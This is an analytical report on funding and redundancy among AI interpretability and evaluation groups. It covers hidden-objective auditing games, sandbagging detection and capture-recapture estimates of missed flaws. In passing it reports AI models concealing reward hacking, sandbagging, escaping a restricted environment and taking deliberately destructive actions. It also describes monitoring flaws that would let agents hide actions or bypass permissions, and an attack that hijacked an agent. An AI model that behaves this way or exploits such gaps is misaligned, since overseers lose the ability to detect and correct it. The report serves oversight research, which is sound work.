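Interpretability is most valuable if it finds problems that other methods miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained the model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

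Amodei, apparently describing the same exercise, wrote that some of the teams had used interpretability tools productively. Marks and colleagues also used black-box techniques, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In one, the investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal something it learned to hide when answering as an assistant.

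The exercise is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective and that interpretability can help them, but much weaker evidence that they needed interpretability. With four teams and one failure, luck matters a great deal. If only one team had lacked interpretability tools and the tools made no difference, that team would still have had a one in four chance of being the one to fail. The same people also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

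### A comparison on 56 models

To get round these limits, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour by varying how they taught it and how they trained the model not to confess. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could make ten guesses and succeeded if one was right.

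| What the agent could use | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing raw text with help from a second model | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, and writing the user's messages with help from a second model | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing how replies begin with help from a second model | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

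The most successful tools used a second model to write many different prompts. Steering the model towards honesty made the agent less successful, because the model then often admitted to faults it did not have. Other interpretability tools did better, but only on some models. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confession. Auditors most need something beyond ordinary questions for those models, although black-box tools also struggled with the hardest group.

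Sparse autoencoders helped the agent little overall, but they did help with one of the easier models, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. With two of the black-box tools, it found the bias 15 times. With another model, an autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent did not work out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

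A human expert might have understood that clue, so the comparison may understate how useful interpretability tools are to an expert. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools to narrow as agents improve. But they planted each behaviour by training the model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave clearer internal traces than a problem that develops by accident. They also had to filter the interpretability tools' output several times before the agent could use it. The need for this filtering is a reason for a funder to support a group that makes existing tools usable before one that proposes another method.

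*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to interpretability from a different blind test, run with staff from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. Probes were better than black-box methods at detecting models that hid their abilities, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding abilities.

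### Interpretability in Anthropic's system cards

Developers have also begun to use interpretability on models they intend to release. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes early versions of the model acting recklessly and deceptively to complete tasks. One version escaped from a restricted environment and publicised how it had done so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's interpretability tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. Anthropic did similar work on Claude Opus 4.7.

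In its later report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. Clearer instructions may help if a model deletes files because it misunderstands what it was told to do, but they are unlikely to be enough if it knows it should not delete them.

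In these examples the bad behaviour was already visible, and interpretability helped to explain it. This falls short of the scan Amodei hoped for, which would find problems nobody has seen. The explanation also depends on Anthropic having labelled the features correctly, and an outside group would need access to the same activations to check the labels.

A newer method could reduce the expert labour involved. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a way to turn an activation directly into readable text, and acknowledges that trained researchers have to interpret the output of older tools carefully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the system writing the text can invent thoughts the model never had. If that problem is manageable, interpretability teams may need fewer people to read features and more to check whether the descriptions are true.

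### Dependence on open models

Outside groups cannot do most of this research on a closed model, because sparse autoencoders and probes need the model's activations, and customers of Anthropic or OpenAI receive text. Independent researchers therefore work mainly on models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Exceptions such as Goodfire's work at OpenAI need the developer's permission.

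Even with an open model, the tools can be expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote that the cost of training a full set of sparse autoencoders was limiting research outside industry. They released a free set, Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models. Goodfire later released autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues used them in their comparison. One organisation's release can save many small groups the same expense, which removes one of the better reasons for them to merge.

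The drawback is that everyone then studies the same few models. Sheshadri's and Taylor's main results both came from Llama 3.3 70B, so a quirk of that model could have affected both. An outside group also can't assume that a method that works on Llama will work on a newer and much larger closed model. If fifteen groups study Llama and none can examine Claude, an agreement giving one of them access to Claude would add more than a sixteenth group.

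University groups can still do useful work within these limits, such as developing methods, repeating experiments and testing whether a tool beats a simple alternative. Kantamneni's study, co-written by Max Tegmark of MIT, is an example.

### How different the organisations are

A field whose research may not pay off has a good reason to try several approaches. Suppose ten groups each follow a different idea, and each idea has an independent 5% chance of becoming really useful. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If all ten follow the same idea, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is only 5%. Ten groups can therefore be a sensible number if they follow different ideas, but far too many if they all follow the same one.

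The specialist organisations fall between these extremes. Goodfire trains sparse autoencoders and sells a platform for studying and changing models. Transluce has built tools for inspecting neurons and has also trained AI agents to find prompts that make a model misbehave, which is closer to evaluation. Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Simplex starts from mathematical theories of prediction and looks for the internal structures that a good predictor should have. The last two approaches differ enough that neither group could easily take over the other's work.

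There is more overlap among the groups that work on features and circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the field had yet to solve, and its contributors came from about a dozen institutions, including Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Harvard and MIT. Despite the number of organisations, much of the field had also chosen the same solution by early 2025. Smith and colleagues wrote that they and much of the community had put a lot of energy into sparse autoencoders.

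A merger would not have protected it either, since one large organisation could have made the same bet. The negative results came from researchers at several institutions, some of whom had helped to build the tools they criticised. Running simple comparisons earlier would probably have saved more effort than closing any of the small groups. Simplex, for instance, had an estimated two staff in 2025, so closing it would free very little money and could end a line of research that few others pursue.

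### What would show that the area has too many people

The present number of interpretability researchers would be hard to justify if, for several years, many different methods failed to improve on simple ones in tasks where access to a model's internals ought to help, such as detecting a lie that the model tells consistently. Another negative result about sparse autoencoders would not be enough, because researchers can change methods.

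Blind audits could test this more directly. A sponsor could give teams the same amount of time to find a flaw in the same model, and let only half of them use interpretability. This would take many teams, because small groups can differ by chance. If eight of ten teams with the tools found the flaw and five of ten without them did, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 35% of the time even if the tools made no difference. Using agents would make it cheaper to repeat the audits, but skilled people should do some of them, since an agent may use a good tool badly. The sponsor should also include problems that arose by accident, because planted ones may be easier to find.

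If developers and evaluators with access to models' internals stop using interpretability when a release is due, its practical value is probably low. Anthropic's repeated use of it is mild evidence in its favour, although a company with such a large interpretability team would probably use the team's work anyway. The evidence would be stronger if an evaluator with no stake in the research paid for the same analysis.

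A funder also has to compare interpretability with the alternatives, such as writing the long tasks that METR lacks or adding a second team of biology testers. This comparison is hard for basic research, whose benefits may come late or never. It is easier for a group that promises a practical tool, because the funder can ask which simple method the group has tried and what the new tool found that the simple method missed. If the group cannot answer after two or three years, it is reasonable to cut its funding. On current evidence, funders have more reason to turn down another group training sparse autoencoders on Gemma or Llama than to close a small group with its own method.

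## How to judge whether an organisation is redundant

An organisation is redundant if closing it would lose little, because others would find the same things. Two groups that train sparse autoencoders on the same open model are an easy case, since either could do the other's work. Most organisations in the field overlap only in part, so a funder who wants to cut waste has to work out which of them others could replace. That requires estimating how often two organisations miss the same flaws, and knowing something about what developers do about the flaws that evaluators report.

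### Four kinds of overlap

Redundancy is plainest when two evaluators run the same test on the same model with the same settings. The second run can expose a mistake in the first, such as a badly built test environment, and it discourages anyone from misreporting a result. But it cannot reveal a flaw that the test was not designed to find.

Exact repetition seems to be rare, at least in public. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, but in only 7.2% of all the combinations that more than one party had reported.

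Different settings may explain many of the gaps, but readers can rarely check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. The collection covers public benchmarks, so evaluators may still be duplicating one another's private tests, such as those for biological weapons. For published scores, though, the field has too little repetition.

Two evaluators can also study the same question with different methods. One might test a model's biological knowledge with written questions while the other runs an uplift study with volunteers. Agreement would make both results more credible, but disagreement might mean the model can supply information that the volunteers could not use.

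Evaluators that ask different questions are not redundant, even if they describe themselves in similar ways. SecureBio and METR both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR's software tasks could not have replaced SecureBio's work on biology.

Spare capacity is harder to value. An evaluator that finds nothing new in a normal year may still be needed if another loses access, or if two developers launch models in the same week. It can help only if it has staff, working tests and a developer willing to give it access. An organisation that last tested an unreleased model two years ago would probably need months to get ready.

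### When both evaluators miss a flaw

Suppose one evaluator misses a flaw with probability q₁ and another with probability q₂. The chance that both miss it is

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, knowing that one evaluator missed a flaw tells you nothing about whether the other did. When it is 1, they always miss the same flaws.

Suppose two evaluators each miss 30% of flaws. The share that both miss is 9% if the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, 19.5% if it is 0.5, and 30% if it is 1. In a model with 100 flaws, each evaluator would find 70, but the second would add 21 new ones to the first's list when ρ is 0, 10 or 11 when it is 0.5, and none when it is 1.

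A weaker evaluator can be the better addition if its misses overlap less with those of the existing evaluator. Suppose the existing evaluator misses 30% of flaws. A funder can add a second that also misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two evaluators' misses, or a weaker one that misses 50% independently of the first. The pair would miss 19.5% of flaws with the stronger addition and 15% with the weaker one.

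The correlation between two evaluators' misses can also be negative, if each evaluator concentrates on what the other tends to overlook. If each misses 30% of problems, the two could in principle catch every problem between them, which would mean a correlation of about −0.43. Nobody will achieve this in practice, but two evaluators that agree in advance to use different methods may do better than two that just work separately.

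A related formula applies when we average several evaluators' estimates of the same quantity, such as the length of task a model can complete. If n equally precise estimates have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. The next table gives this effective number of estimates.

| Evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
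| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

The effective number of evaluators never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, thirty evaluators provide less information than two independent ones, and five provide about as much as two with a correlation of 0.2. A funder who wants a more reliable measurement would do better to pay for a different method than for a sixth team using the same method as the first five.

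### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Nobody knows q and ρ for real evaluators, because nobody knows how many flaws a model has. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for two teams that look for flaws in the same model.

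If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. For example, if the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common, the first team has found two-thirds of the second team's flaws. If it has also found two-thirds of all flaws, there are 30 in total. Together the teams know of 25, so about five remain to be found. If they had only three in common, the estimated total would be 100, and the teams would know of 32.

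High overlap is therefore reassuring only if the teams could have found different things. Suppose the model has 100 flaws and both teams use a method that can reveal only 30 of them. The first team finds two-thirds of those 30 and the second finds half. On average they will report 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, and the estimate will again be 30. That is 25 different flaws in total, so the teams appear to have found nearly all of them, when 75 remain.

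A third team with a different method could tell these two situations apart. If there are only 30 flaws and the first two teams have found 25 of them between them, about eight of every ten flaws the third team finds should already be known. If there are 100 flaws, and the third team's method can reveal any of them, only two or three of every ten should already be known.

The estimate can also be too high. If teams divide the work between them, their findings will overlap little even if they have found almost everything, so the method suits teams that searched the same areas. A small overlap makes the estimate unreliable. In the example with three shared flaws, one more would lower the estimate from 100 to 75, and one fewer would raise it to 150. The result depends, too, on which findings are counted as the same. "The model flatters users" and "the model encourages users' delusions" could be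 one flaw or two.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Separate staff and institutions may do little to make mistakes independent. The classic evidence comes from software engineering, where some designers of safety-critical systems had several teams write the same program and used the majority output, hoping that different programmers would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this hope with 27 students at two American universities. Each student worked alone to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

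But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases. Independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases, based on the statistics that Knight and Leveson report. On two occasions eight programs failed at once, and programs from different universities often failed together. About half of the faults in their preliminary analysis involved two or more programs.

Some of the shared faults were natural misunderstandings. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They also thought that ordinary testing might remove individual slips but leave the common errors.

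Both explanations could apply to AI evaluators. Two organisations with different staff may both miss a flaw because it appears only after a very long conversation, which neither has time to run. The factor of ten does not apply, though. If two evaluators each miss 30% of flaws, they would both miss 9% of flaws if their misses were independent, and they can both miss at most 30%, which is about three times as many.

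The experiment used short programs, mostly inexperienced programmers and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program. When supporters of the voting method attacked the study, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their claim was that extra versions could improve reliability by less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they were useless.

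### Evaluators that share AI graders

Unlike those students, many AI evaluators use language models to score answers or read transcripts. Language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so evaluators who rely on them can share those errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Some agreement above 33% is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But errors were also more correlated between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may be less useful as second opinions.

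A grader with this weakness overrates models that are less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found the effect was stronger for models from the grader's own company. An evaluator that used Claude to grade Claude could report too high a score, and a second evaluator that did the same would confirm it.

Using many different models does not remove the problem. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to shortlist a quarter of the applicants for a job. About 20% of applicants were on nobody's shortlist, while independent random choices would have left out 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, which would have given the employers a good reason to agree. Still, when one AI grader overlooks a flaw, many others may overlook it too.

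Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the effective-number formula to AI judges. They asked which of two answers was better and compared the judges' choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges.

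Adding five small open models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a high effective number doesn't make up for less competent judges. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed group.

Evaluators that use different types of AI judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and suggests that one cause may be reading the scoring instructions too literally. If so, two evaluators that use the same scoring guide could share errors even if their graders are unrelated.

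The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing outputs, because a difference in scores might otherwise come from the grader rather than the model. But any mistake the common grader makes affects every result, which complicates standardisation. The network also recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and evaluators can keep some independence by having different people do these checks.

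The investigators of the Hugging Face attack came from METR and Redwood Research, but they relied on the same AI agents for most of the analysis. A third organisation that used those agents could have made the same mistakes.

### Pooling the runs of one auditing agent

Running the first evaluator's tools again provides some of the benefit of a second evaluator at lower cost. In 2025 Anthropic built three AI agents to help it audit models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, one agent investigated models using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and researchers could run many audits in parallel.

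Anthropic gave the investigator a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that a single investigation found the root cause 10–13% of the time, and that a "super-agent" combining the findings of several investigations found it 42% of the time. If each investigation succeeded or failed independently, four or five would be enough to reach 42%, provided the super-agent could tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

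These runs came from one organisation using one type of agent, so one run missed much of what it did by chance rather than because of a consistent weakness. If a second evaluator would use the same agent and tools, a funder may get more for the money by paying the first evaluator for extra runs.

Repeating an evaluation stops helping when every run misses the same thing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of its three agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. A second evaluator would be most useful if it could find the other three.

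Sheshadri and colleagues later trained a model to praise the work of Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. Their agent consistently missed this in ordinary conversation because it had no reason to present itself as an Anthropic researcher, and a hundred more such conversations might not have helped. The agent succeeded with a tool that got the model to write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent saw how differently the model treated them.

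### Two bodies and one model

Cases where two organisations tested the same model could show how much evaluators overlap in practice. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with their in-house tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies often publish such work late or not at all, which can leave them with blind spots. They also thought no single team could explore every useful test.

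The two companies tested for mostly different things. Anthropic looked for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, while OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks, false statements, scheming, and whether models prioritise instructions correctly. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at prioritising instructions but less good at resisting jailbreaks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

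The exchange supports having more than one team, since two of the world's best-resourced teams left so much for each other to examine. But it gives no figure for overlap, because the companies described types of behaviour rather than separate flaws that could be matched, and outsiders cannot tell which problems each company already knew about. Anthropic also used a Claude agent to hold the conversations and Claude to score them, with people reviewing some of the work. Anthropic did not normally tell the scorer which model it was assessing, but the scores could still have favoured Claude's habits.

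Government testers have produced a clearer example of a unique finding. In July 2025, US CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities even though OpenAI had done its own security testing, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's experts at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI credited the discovery to the team's knowledge of both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security.

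Organisations that test the same model can look redundant when they are checking for different risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had tested early and final versions of o3, and it named five. Three of them specialise in different risks, so each risk may have been checked only once.

Joint tests, such as the American and British institutes' evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, save work, but if institutes compare notes as they go, readers get something closer to one estimate than two. Institutes could still save most of that work by sharing tests but recording their findings separately until both have finished. The separate records would also give them the figures for a capture–recapture estimate.

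### A rule for adding or keeping an organisation

These considerations suggest that an organisation is worth having if u × a × v is greater than c, where u is the number of flaws a year that only this organisation would find, a is the chance that someone acts on each one, v is the value of acting on it, and c is the organisation's yearly cost.

The cost should include the developer's staff time and what the evaluator's staff would otherwise have achieved. "Flaws" should include errors in other people's findings, since showing that a reported danger is not real can also change a decision. The value v is the hardest to estimate, because one flaw may be trivial and another may help someone make a weapon. A funder can leave v out at first and compare organisations on the cost per serious flaw that someone acts on, which is c/(u × a).

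Suppose two evaluators both look for deceptive behaviour in the same models. The first finds 20 serious flaws a year. The second finds 15, including 10 that the first also finds, and costs $3 million a year. Developers act on 40% of the flaws the second reports, so they act on two of its five unique flaws, at a cost of $1.5 million each. If the two evaluators had only three flaws in common, the second would contribute 12 unique flaws, and the cost per unique flaw acted on would fall to $625,000.

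The result improves slightly when we count the second evaluator's value as a backup. If there is a 10% chance that the first evaluator loses access for a year, and all 15 flaws the second one finds would then be unique, the expected number of unique flaws rises from five to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The cost of each flaw that leads to action falls to $1.25 million.

Before closing the second evaluator, a funder should find out why the first missed those five flaws. A funder can learn very little about this from similar mission statements. If the first evaluator ran out of time, it might find the flaws with a longer testing window or more runs, for much less than $3 million. If the second had better access, the developer could extend that access to the first. But if the second team thinks about deception differently, closing it would probably lose its findings, and a merger would preserve them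 only if the merged organisation kept the team's method.

It may also be cheaper to increase a than u. If developers acted on 80% of findings instead of 40%, the second evaluator's cost per useful flaw would halve, even if it found no more flaws. An evaluator whose reports nobody reads fails the test even if all its findings are unique. This is a good reason to follow the French institute's advice to settle, before testing, which results would change a decision.

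The recent three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, by one researcher each from METR and Redwood, passes easily. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one of the vulnerabilities they found would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

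At $300,000 a year for each researcher, 30 working days cost about $41,000, not counting the report or OpenAI's staff time. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not verified this, so *a* is probably high but uncertain. A funder would need to know what each organisation found to judge whether the exercise needed both.

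### OpenAI's four assessors

By the same rule, none of the four organisations in OpenAI's embedded pilot looks redundant on paper, because each has a different task. The tasks overlap slightly, as the table shows.

| Assessor | Closest overlap | What it might find that others would miss | What affects the chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | METR, on behaviour that monitoring misses | Training that rewards a model for undermining controls | OpenAI may redact evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
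| Goodfire | OpenAI's own interpretability researchers | Problems visible only in internal computations | Findings go straight to people who can change the training |
| METR | Apollo, on the same question | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can change later training, but METR starts with one run |
| Transluce | Apollo, on whether tests reveal sabotage | Weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests | The public report leaves out models used only internally |

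The overlaps are mostly useful. Mowshowitz quotes the claims that Apollo will check, and one of them is that strong tests do not lead models to subvert their controls. If OpenAI's own tests are weak, Apollo and Transluce could each discover it in a different way.

Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it less of an outside check but may also make its findings the most likely to lead to action. OpenAI should probably pay for such work itself, while donors who want the public to have an independent view get more from the other three.

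The assessors may share blind spots with OpenAI as well as with one another. Apollo Research has already worked with OpenAI on testing methods for training models not to scheme. That experience will help Apollo work quickly, but Apollo may also have absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions about where to look. All four assessors rely on OpenAI's records, and if those omit some of what the agents did, four assessors could miss it as easily as one. This is a realistic worry because of the vulnerability that could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring.

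A fifth assessor working on the same terms would have the same weakness. OpenAI could reduce it by giving one of the existing four broader access, or by inviting someone with a different source of evidence, such as interviews with employees the company did not select. The pilot also has too little overlap for anyone to estimate what all four assessors have missed. OpenAI could add a little, for example by having METR and Apollo each review the same few hundred transcripts and record their findings before comparing them.

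### The missing data

Funders cannot yet apply the rule with real figures. For each evaluation, they would need:

- a dated list of what each evaluator found, with a rating of its severity, from before the evaluator saw anyone else's results
- a note of which flaws the developer already knew about
- the reason, where anyone can establish it, why another evaluator missed a flaw
- the developer's response, and whether an outsider confirmed that it worked
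- the working days and money spent, including the developer's staff time
- the tests, AI graders and other tools that each evaluator used
- results on models with planted flaws, where someone knows the true number

Planting flaws is the best way to measure ρ directly, because a sponsor can see which ones each evaluator missed, though planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend testing AI judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which shows how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

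Confidentiality explains some of the gaps. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. But capture–recapture needs only the number of flaws each of two evaluators found and the number they both found, and publishing those counts would not reveal how to exploit a flaw. A trusted body, such as a regulator or the AI Evaluator Forum, could match the evaluators' lists in private and publish the counts. The forum could start by adding them to the disclosures in AEF-1.
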